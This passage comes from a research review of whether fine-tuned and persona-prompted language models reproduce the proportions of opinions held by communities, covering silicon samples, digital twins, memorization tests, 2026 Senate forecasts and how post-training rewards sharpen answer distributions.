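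The models copied much of their output: among tweets generated with the best opening, 65% of the Republican model's and 70% of the Democratic model's also appeared in the training text. Copying does not in itself count against the proportion claim, since a model that repeated every tweet as often as it occurred would reproduce the proportions perfectly, though it would be no more informative than a search of the tweets. With so much copying, a thousand samples can make the results look more precise than they are, because the Republican collection contained only 27 tweets with the phrase "labor unions" and 21 with "Hispanic people". Jiang and colleagues made ten passes through the tweets when training each model, and they recommend fewer to researchers who want less repetition.

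They also trained a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and asked it to respond first as a Democrat and then as a Republican. It was right on 38 to 53% of the items, depending on the opening. GPT-2 without training on the tweets was right on 72 to 77%, and always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. The researchers suspect that the two sides' feelings canceled out in the combined text.

The lack of labels may be another reason. Few people begin a tweet with "As a Democrat, I think", and nothing in the training text marked which side had written each tweet. The combined model could have learned the right mix of opinions about Biden without learning which opinions went with which party. Andreas's network learned to separate its authors without labels, but each of its articles contained ten statements from one author, and a single tweet contains far fewer clues.

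### News audiences

Researchers can also define a community by what its members read. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, to a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. They turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as one where "necessary" or "unnecessary" could describe closing most businesses. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of the word and its synonyms, then divided the total by the original BERT's probability for the word. They compared these scores with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main source of news.

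The scores correlated at 0.458 with the shares of people who chose each answer. BERT without the news reached 0.274, and a simpler model based on three-word sequences reached 0.237. The news helped, but a correlation of 0.458 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the answers. On 22 questions about the economy, the correlation was 0.104. It was higher for questions about how the country's economy had been doing (0.376) and negative for questions about the respondents' own past finances, which people can judge without the news.

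These correlations are evidence for the acquisition claim, but they don't test the proportion claim, because the scores are not shares. A word whose probability rises from 1% to 2% gets the same score as one that rises from 40% to 80%. Also, journalists wrote the text, but the researchers wanted the opinions of the journalists' audience. That audience may agree with the journalists because the coverage was persuasive or because people choose outlets they already agree with. Chu and colleagues say they did not measure causes.

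### One answer per community

By 2024, researchers were fine-tuning larger, post-trained models, which can answer survey questions directly. For *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o posts from five political and three diet forums on Reddit. GPT-4o wrote questions about each topic and predicted how each forum would answer them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 on the open-ended questions and tested them on the multiple-choice ones.

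The table shows how often the models agreed with the answer key on political topics that the training had not covered.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the forum's views | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| Naming the forum in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 54.9 | 64.2 |
| Both | 60.9 | 66.5 |

Fine-tuning alone was no better than naming the forum for GPT-3.5 and barely better for Llama, so both models must have learned a fair amount about these communities before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and naming the forum together raised scores by a few points. GPT-4o had also written the answer key, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the fine-tuned models' scores.

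The design also removes any disagreement within a forum. GPT-4o gave one answer per forum to each question. The researchers sampled each fine-tuned model 20 times and kept the majority answer. If 70% of a forum's members prefer one option, a model that picks it 70% of the time will nearly always get the same score as one that always picks it. The researchers admit that single answers ignore the spread of opinion and may exclude minorities.

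*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 to predict how groups of people answer survey questions. The version trained on only the most common answer to each question matched the spread of answers worst. Training on many copies of each question, with answers drawn in proportion to how often people gave them, worked much better, and training directly on the percentages worked best.

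Chu, He and colleagues (2024), a group that included most of the Reddit team, fine-tuned Llama 3 on tweets from six communities interested in dieting and body image, then generated 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* reports that in five of the communities, these tweets were closer in meaning to the real ones than tweets from a model that was not fine-tuned but had 250 real tweets in its prompt. In the sixth, which discussed weight-loss drugs, the fine-tuned model's tweets were about twice as far from the real ones as the prompted model's. Before the comparison, the team deleted duplicates, near copies of real tweets and tweets with improbable wording. This was a sensible check against copying, but it changes the proportions of opinions in the sample, because an opinion that the model expressed 200 times in the same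 words counts only once.

The team then gave the six models a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for eating disorders. On its measure of concern about weight, the model trained on a community that promoted eating disorders scored 45, compared with 13 for the model trained on a community that opposed them. These scores rank the communities plausibly, but the team again kept only the majority answer, this time out of 50. On a yes-or-no question, a community where 40% of members had a harmful belief would therefore look the same as one where nobody did.

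Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 on speeches by members of five groups in the European Parliament. They then gave the resulting models a questionnaire of 22 statements on which the parties' positions were known. The models matched the positions of the Greens, the left-wing group and the far-right group better than those of the center-right and social-democratic groups. The amount of text does not explain this, since the center-right group had 25,455 speeches and the Greens had 6,398. Chalkidis and Brandl suspect that the two large groups were harder to learn because their members hold a wider range of views. A model that had learned that range would still have scored badly, because the answer key had only one position per party on each statement.

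### Opinions left over from the original model

Opinions that a fine-tuned model keeps from its earlier training can also distort a poll of a community. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, separately on six collections of online discussions. They prompted the models with 266 questions about 15 social groups, sampled 50 replies to each, and scored the replies' sentiment from −1 to 1.

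The model of a Christian forum averaged 0.32 for Christians and 0.08 for Muslims, a gap of 0.24. GPT-Neo itself already had a gap of 0.13, so the forum doesn't explain all of it. The model of a Muslim forum had almost no gap, with 0.17 for Christians and 0.14 for Muslims. Wald and Pfahler did not score what the forums' members had written about each group, so their results can't show whether the models matched the forums. Some of the differences may also come from the scoring. Every model scored as more positive about rich people than poor people, but the scoring program treats "poor" as a negative word.

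Training a new model only on the community's text would avoid leftover influence from earlier training data, but few communities write enough. Jiang and colleagues tried this with the tweets they had collected, and the resulting models agreed with the survey on 86 to 91% of the items, fewer than the best fine-tuned models. They think the fine-tuned models did better because the original GPT-2 already contained some information about the people and groups named in the survey items.

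Historians have more text, since their community can be everyone who published in a period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples produced a fairly good imitation of the style. They tentatively concluded that reliably simulating past opinions may require a model trained only on text from the past.

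One such model is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) took moral questions from old opinion surveys and asked people to predict the model's answers. It recorded only one reference answer per question, which was enough for its purpose but doesn't show how often the model would give each answer. Comparing the model's answers with the survey results is also a problem because the surveys began in 1936, after the model's text ends.

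*Chronologic* (2026) aims for models that can answer from a specific point of view, such as that of "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", but cautions that a model of a whole period may struggle to do this. This is the problem of conditional shares again. Even if a model had the right mix of opinions for 1870s America, it might not have learned which ones fashion writers held.

### Larger models and particular events

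GPT-2 and BERT are old models, and a current one probably wouldn't mistake "No vegetarian options" for praise. But recent studies have found subtler versions of the same failure in more capable models.

In *RedditPersona* (2026), Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.1, a post-trained model with 3 billion parameters, on Reddit comments about city life and well-being. Each training example named the community, a label the combined Twitter model lacked. The researchers compared the sentiment of generated and real comments using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence from 0.30 to between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on how they divided users into communities.

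A version trained on all the comments pooled, without community names, scored 0.09, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning how people on Reddit write in general. When the researchers treated each subreddit (a Reddit forum) as a community, a classifier could identify the community behind a generated comment more often than with any other grouping, but the generated comments as a whole resembled real ones least. This may be because the model exaggerated what was typical of each subreddit. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and cut off the least likely tokens, which would make rare opinions even rarer.

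Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested reactions to particular events. They collected 9,947 highly rated comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without fine-tuning either model, to write one comment for each post. GPT-5 then labeled the tone of every comment, real or generated. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

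| Information in the prompt | Sarcastic comments (%) | Tone matches a real comment on the same post (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The article only | 37.3 | 36 |
| The article and the subreddit's name | 30.2 | 35 |
| The same, plus the subreddit's description and an instruction to reason step by step | 22.2 | 31 |
| Real comments | 22.2 | – |

With the most detailed prompt, the model was sarcastic exactly as often as real users, but its tone matched theirs on fewer posts than when it was given no information about the subreddit. Wen and colleagues suspect it had learned how much sarcasm to produce overall but not which news provokes it. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of sarcasm was also close to the real one, at 22.5%, and its tone matched on 31% of posts, the same as when it was given only the article.

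Averages over all the subreddits also hid opposite changes. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a subreddit's name improved its match with the tone of real comments in 79 subreddits and worsened it in 85. The averages also hid that both models were too negative about news that the real users had not taken badly.

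## Comparing general-purpose models with national surveys

Fine-tuning requires a body of text from every group a researcher wants to poll. Most researchers who simulate survey respondents skip fine-tuning. They give a general-purpose model a persona prompt, such as a description of a 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who goes to church every week, and record its answers. They repeat this for a thousand or more descriptions and call the answers a silicon sample. Some companies now use this method instead of asking real people, according to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026).

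Persona prompts change what the model has to get right. The result of a silicon sample is a weighted average:

overall share = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share of the group that gives the answer).

The researcher takes each group's share of the population from a census or an earlier survey, and the model supplies only the answers. Suppose 60% of a town's households own their homes and 40% rent, and the model's answers put the mayor's approval at 50% among owners and 30% among renters. The overall figure is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30, or 42%. Renters' weight stays at 40% even if they wrote three-quarters of the posts in the training text.

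A silicon sample can therefore correct for some groups writing more than others, but not for differences within a group, such as renters who post being angrier than renters who don't. The correction also works only if the model has learned each group's opinions separately, and the restaurant reviews and partisan tweets showed that a model can easily fail to do so.

### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method to political science in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They proposed that researchers test a model for "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in its output match those in real human groups. They tested GPT-3, a base model, with short first-person descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each description covered race,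 gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other traits, and ended partway through a sentence about how the person had voted. They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the candidates' names as the next word.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 (%) | Republican share, survey (%) | Correlation between individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 0.92 |
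| 2020 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 0.94 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, meaning they treat each vote as the result of a hidden, continuous leaning and estimate how closely those leanings agree. When votes are evenly divided, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.90 corresponds to getting 86% of individual votes right, and 0.94 to 89%.

GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so it could not have memorized how people voted that year. Yet the correlation between its predictions and people's votes was highest in 2020, while the error in its estimate of the overall vote share grew from 1.3 points in 2012 to 6.0. A model can therefore predict individual votes well and still misjudge the overall result, which is what pollsters are hired to estimate.

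The descriptions also included the person's party, which is a strong predictor of their vote. About nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its presidential candidate, so a rule based only on party would do nearly as well for those people. In a harder test in the same paper, GPT-3 filled in one survey answer at a time from a person's other answers. The researchers then measured the association between each pair of variables with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, the values in the human and simulated data differed by only 0.026 on average. This is good evidence for the acquisition claim, since GPT-3 must have learned from text which opinions and backgrounds go together.

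Santurkar and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared models' answers with the public's on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, covering 60 demographic groups. Without persona prompts, the gap between the models' answers and the public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people, were poorly represented by every model. Persona prompts usually brought a model's answers slightly closer to a group's, but the model still matched some groups better than others.

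Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to a post-trained model from Anthropic. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers toward that country's, but the new answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not necessarily bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language. This is compatible with the finding by Buyl and colleagues that the language of the prompt changes how models describe politicians, because an answer can change with the language without moving toward what its speakers think.

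### Right averages and too little disagreement

The most influential criticism came from Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They gave ChatGPT profiles of respondents to the same academic survey and asked it to rate 11 social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but ChatGPT's ratings varied much less from one respondent to the next than the respondents' own did.

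Too little spread in the simulated answers is a problem even for a researcher who only wants the average, because statisticians calculate the margin of error from that spread. Suppose residents' ratings of the mayor have a standard deviation of 30 points. A survey of 1,000 residents then has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. If 1,000 simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same formula gives 0.6. The researcher would report a figure that looks three times as precise as a real survey's, and could make it look more precise still by generating more respondents, without reducing the model's own error.

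The spread of the ratings also matters in explaining opinions. Social scientists use regression to estimate, for example, how much warmer older people feel toward the police than younger people of the same party, income and education. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and simulated ratings. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have reported an effect in the wrong direction in roughly one case in seven. The averages can still be right, because such errors may cancel out.

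Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in a prompt's wording changed the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Companies update commercial models over time. Researchers can avoid these changes by using a downloadable model whose weights stay fixed, but its answers will still be sensitive to wording.

### What a multiple-choice answer measures

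Some critics doubt that a model's answer to a survey question measures an opinion. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about topics such as their education and work. The researchers took the answers from the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters. These answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. For example, models tended to favor the letter A. When the researchers randomized the order and averaged the results, the answers were spread more evenly across the options, whatever the model's size or training text.

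A model with no opinion can produce this pattern. Suppose it gives 55% to the first option, 25% to the second, 15% to the third and 5% to the fourth, whatever the options say. If the options are always in the same order, it appears to have a firm view. Across all possible orders, each answer appears in each position equally often, so each averages 25%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model often seems to "represent" one group better than another because that group's answers are more evenly divided, as with Mongolia in the ranking by Liu and colleagues. Any list of the groups or countries a model resembles most could therefore reflect only how evenly each one is divided. Researchers can check this by comparing the list with the one they would get from answers spread evenly across the options.

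The objection is much weaker against silicon samples. A model that ignores the content of a question gives the same answers for every persona, so it could not distinguish Trump voters from Clinton voters, which GPT-3 did. Census questions also make little sense for a program with no job or schooling, and a persona at least gives it a basis for answering. Position effects still add noise to comparisons between groups and make the groups look more alike, and randomizing the order cannot undo this.

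In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed studies that had given models the political compass test, the questionnaire Feng and colleagues used. Most of these studies had forced the model to choose one of the listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their forced choices also changed when the researchers reworded the instruction to choose or paraphrased the statements, and the answers changed again when the models could write freely about the subject.

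How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone worried about what a chatbot tells users about taxes should read what it writes about taxes, as Buyl and colleagues did for politicians, because few users ask for an answer from A to D. But a researcher who wants to predict the result of a multiple-choice survey has to predict multiple-choice answers. People's answers also depend on wording, so survey designers ask a question several ways. Ceron and colleagues did the same with models.

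Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 defensible ways of setting up a silicon sample. They differed greatly in how well they recovered the ranking of respondents, the distribution of answers and the correlations between questionnaires, and a setup that did well on one of these often did badly on another. A researcher who already has the human data can therefore nearly always find a setup that matches some part of it, and may be tempted to choose that one, but a researcher who needs a silicon sample because there are no human data can't tell which setup to use.

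### Does the model know anything about groups?

By 2026 models were far more capable than GPT-3, and several teams tested whether that had solved the problem. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Persona prompts described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

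The models' answers for the groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This baseline assumes that groups don't differ, but a model with some knowledge of society can still do worse. The table shows how this can happen when 55% of homeowners and 45% of renters approve of the mayor and the two groups are the same size.

| Method | Owners (%) | Renters (%) | Gap (points) | Average error (points) |
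|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 55 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Survey average for both | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Model that exaggerates the gap | 70 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| Model with the right gap, too favorable overall | 65 | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| Model that shrinks the gap slightly | 53 | 47 | 6 | 2 |

All three hypothetical models correctly predict that owners like the mayor more, but only the last is more accurate than the baseline. Most groups defined by sex, age or income differ modestly on most questions, so a small error in the overall level or a slight exaggeration of the group differences is enough to make a model less accurate than the baseline.

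The comparison also somewhat favors the baseline, because it uses the survey's own average, which the models had to estimate. A company that hasn't run a survey can't use this baseline. The comparison is still a fair test of a narrower claim often made for silicon samples, that they can break down a known total into groups too small to survey. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, apply a similar standard to American and international surveys by comparing models with ordinary statistical methods fitted to part of the human data.

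Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. One would expect this if these groups wrote less of the training text, though survey comparisons can't confirm the cause. Smaller groups in a survey also have noisier averages, which would make any prediction look worse. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the errors for people with low incomes or little education, who are not rare in a national survey.

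The models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions they erased real differences, such as in people's reported access to services, while they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a researcher cannot use the error measured in one model to correct another's results.

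### Too far apart or too close together

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, September 2026), Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated respondents that each receive detailed information about one real person. The researchers compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls and concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

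The accompanying chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. An early example was the 99% approval rating that Santurkar and colleagues got for Joe Biden. Models have since improved greatly at almost everything else, so the failure does not seem to be simply a lack of ability.

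Pew has an interest in the outcome because its work depends on interviewing people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*, states its policy as "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Pew may therefore be readier to publish unfavorable findings about simulated respondents. But researchers with no survey business have reached similar conclusions about digital twins. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, using twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people averaged only about 0.2. The distortions it lists include stereotyping and too little difference between individuals.

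*Necessary for What?* (2026) found the opposite error, that models make groups look more alike than they are. Its experiments varied how much demographic information the model received and whether the profile belonged to the respondent or to someone else. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. Circumstances may be easier to predict because income and age limit them directly, whereas being a Methodist doesn't directly limit what someone thinks of a zoning law.

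Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers turn a model's output into percentages, since the same output can understate or exaggerate the division between groups. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans approve of the mayor, and the model gives an approving answer a probability of 65% for each Democratic persona and 35% for each Republican one. A researcher who averages the probabilities finds a gap of 30 points, while the real gap is 50. Another researcher who records only the most likely answer for each persona finds that all Democrats approve and no Republicans do, a gap of 100 points.

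This can't be the whole explanation, because Ratto found in a single study that models understated differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. A model may exaggerate a difference where a stereotype exists and show none where people have written little about one. Post-training may matter too, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models understated the differences between groups and post-trained models exaggerated them.

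*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a way to find demographic differences that models invent. The researchers changed only one demographic detail in a profile and checked whether the answer changed. Models reacted to every detail, including ones that made no such difference among people. A model may treat any detail in a prompt as relevant because people who write stories rarely mention a character's religion for no reason. The researchers also found that simulated respondents gave too narrow a range of answers and were too consistent. For example, a simulated sample would include too few people who dislike the mayor but like the mayor's bus lane.

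The same paper raises a problem for future tests. If companies publish simulated answers as if people had given them, developers may collect those answers as training text. Later models would then learn to repeat earlier models' mistakes, and surveys that contain simulated answers could no longer reveal those mistakes.

### Remembering polls

If a model correctly estimates that 80% of Republicans oppose a policy, its training text may have included a news report about a poll. The model may also have inferred the figure from what Republicans write about similar policies, or applied a crude rule that Republicans oppose whatever Democrats propose. Comparing the estimate with the poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second method would be much use for a new question.

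A model that has memorized a published poll result has learned a fact, but it may have learned nothing from the opinions people expressed in their own words. So when a model matches a widely reported poll, this is weak evidence that repeated samples reproduce the proportions of opinions in its training text.

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin tested how well 18 models of widely different sizes predicted individuals' policy opinions and overall public opinion, using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey. Performance varied greatly across models, and the researchers found grounds to doubt the models' reasoning. The results were also very sensitive to prompt wording, although a model that had memorized the poll or had a stable representation of the group should have given similar answers each time.

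The models were weak on uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. Such groups are a good test because simple rules about how Black voters and Republicans answer make conflicting predictions for them, and news reports rarely give separate figures that a model could have memorized. Advocates of silicon samples often present the ability to study small groups as the method's main advantage, since a normal survey of 1,000 people includes only a handful of Black Republicans.

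Rewording a familiar question is another way to test for memorization. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios that earlier researchers had used to compare models with people. Models' ratings of the new versions matched people's significantly less well, although the drop varied from model to model. The models may have memorized how people judged the published scenarios, or their ratings may not have reflected small changes that altered an act's moral meaning for human readers. Either way, a good match on a published question doesn't guarantee a good match on a reworded version.

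Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human panels, has tested new questions in a series of reports. It has a direct commercial interest in silicon samples failing, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, though its comparisons are easy to understand. In the first report, it wrote personas for 1,500 of its own respondents and asked GPT-4o mini how each would answer three questions. Two were standard American polling questions, on approval of Donald Trump and which party people would vote for in congressional elections. The third was a new question about housing zoning.

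Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that simulated samples came within about two points of the survey on frequently polled questions but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Errors were larger within each party than in the total. A company is unlikely to pay for another estimate of presidential approval, since news outlets already publish them. It wants to know what people think of its new product, so the error on newer questions is more relevant.

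In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried a newer model, GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, and added to the profiles whether people had voted and one of their attitudes. Neither change reliably improved accuracy, and the extra information sometimes reduced it. This fits the finding that models react to every detail in a profile, since each new fact gives the model another chance to overreact.

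### The 2026 Senate elections

A language model can't have memorized the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns finalized their forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the vote. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a statistical model of the electorate, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

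They compared the forecast margins between the two main parties with preliminary results from November 5. A result of 54% to 46% counts as a margin of eight points. They summarized the errors with the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error across races, which gives large misses extra weight.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
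| Average error toward Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Remaining error after removing that average (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared error is the sum of the squared average error and the squared remaining error. About 65% of the polls' advantage in squared error came from leaning less toward the Republicans on average. The simulated voters were only 0.9 points worse on the differences between states. The comparison covers 14 races, and the number of correctly called winners differed by one, so it does not establish that polls would do better every time.

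The real polls also erred toward the Republicans that year. One likely reason the simulated voters did so is that the researchers had matched the electorate to the 2024 vote. The forecast could register a swing since then only through the updated party figures or if GPT-6 Sol predicted that people had changed their minds. Its training ended before the last weeks of the campaign, so it could not have learned about changes in that period from news coverage in its training data.

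The design also makes it hard to credit the model with all of its accuracy. Ballots and surveys of real people supplied the number of Republicans and Democrats in each state, and party alone predicts most votes. A comparison with a forecast in which every persona votes with their party would show what GPT-6 Sol added. Morris, Leff and Enns describe elections as arguably the best case for the method, and few other survey questions can be answered so reliably from a single line of a profile.

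They also compared groups of simulated voters with the same groups in the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated voters got the direction of most divisions right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The errors were largest for young voters, independents who leaned toward neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. The profile of an independent who did not vote in 2024 contains neither a party nor a past vote, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about people of that age, sex and education.

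## The same models before and after post-training

Almost all silicon samples since GPT-3 have come from post-trained models. When such a model gets a group's opinions wrong, the error may come from its pre-training text or from its post-training. Comparing a base model with the assistant its developers made from it helps separate these two causes, because both learned from the same pre-training text.

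### What rewards do to a 60/40 split

Developers usually post-train a model in stages. They train it on demonstrations of good answers, then on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and then on rewards, which are scores for the model's own answers. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_base).

Here π is the model in training, π_base is the model it started from, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (In practice, the starting model has usually been through the demonstration stage already.) GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work from the known solution to this problem:

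π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The probability of each answer y is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of a base model's samples praise the mayor and 40% criticize the mayor. If praise gets 0.5 more reward than criticism and β is 0.5, the factor for praise is e (about 2.72) times the factor for criticism. The odds of praise rise from 60:40 to about 163:40, so about 80% of samples now praise the mayor. At β = 0.1, the same gap in reward multiplies the odds by about 148, and criticism almost disappears.

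| Extra reward for praise | Praise / criticism at β = 0.5 (%) | Praise / criticism at β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 0.1 | 64.7 / 35.3 | 80.3 / 19.7 |
| 0.5 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 99.6 / 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 35.6 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 99.0 |

If the rewards are equal, the shares stay at 60/40 however weak the penalty is. A researcher who polls the model wants this property, but GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a defect because they want a model to produce rare good solutions as often as common ones. Their remedy raises the rewards of rare good answers until all good answers are equally likely. This would bring back variety but not the original proportions, since 60/40 would become 50/50.

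Equal rewards may also fail to preserve the shares in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for every valid answer and 0 for every invalid one. The ideal result would drop the invalid answers and keep the base model's proportions among the rest, but a real network may be unable to represent it. In that case, the paper predicts that training with a small β pushes the network toward a few answers that are sure to be valid. If the reward is for polite comments, a model could get the full reward by repeating one polite sentence.

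Some developers leave out the penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes models toward a single outcome, and the penalty only opposes that pressure.

### Where the gaps in reward come from

Rewards can favor praise for a mayor even though few developers would intend it, because many rewards are based on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the gap in reward between two answers to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that praises the mayor, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the base model is also split 60/40, like the writers of its training text, and β = 0.1, the trained model praises the mayor 98.9% of the time.

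The raters may also not be expressing their own opinions. A rater who despises the mayor but has been told to prefer courteous answers will often choose the answer that praises the mayor. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare this kind of training to a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and to content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They examined OpenAI's public documents about this training from 2017 onward. In the process they describe, developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behavior, and disagreements get filtered out or collapsed. They conclude that the process falls short of established survey standards, including in how it defines the population and combines the answers.

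Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another source of gaps in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the base model's probability for it, so a positive α means that raters favor typical text. Among equally useful answers, the solution then becomes

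π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β).

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 2.14, and a 60/40 split becomes 70/30. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the split becomes 94/6.

The value of 0.57 comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model. This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable text, but part of α could reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more predictable. The size of α also depends on the rating scale and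 on the use of average probabilities per token, so the 70/30 and 94/6 splits only illustrate the formula.

A preference for typical text favors common wordings, as a low temperature does, so it can make a minority opinion more frequent in a model's samples if the people who hold it all use the same words.

### Three pairs of models and 59 survey questions

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested how much post-training changes models' answers to survey questions. They compared the base and post-trained versions of three models: Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The 59 questions, each with four options, came from a Pew survey about economic inequality. Each model answered every question once without a persona and once as a member of each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with upper incomes, and Protestants.

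For each question and condition, a model wrote 100 free-text answers, and another language model sorted them into the survey's options. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant might already have said, "I am a Democrat." The researchers instructed the post-trained models to answer as a participant with that trait or, when there was no persona, to give answers reflecting the full range of American opinion. They also sampled these models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

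The table gives each model's average distance from the survey, for sampled answers and for the percentages it stated when asked directly. Lower is better.

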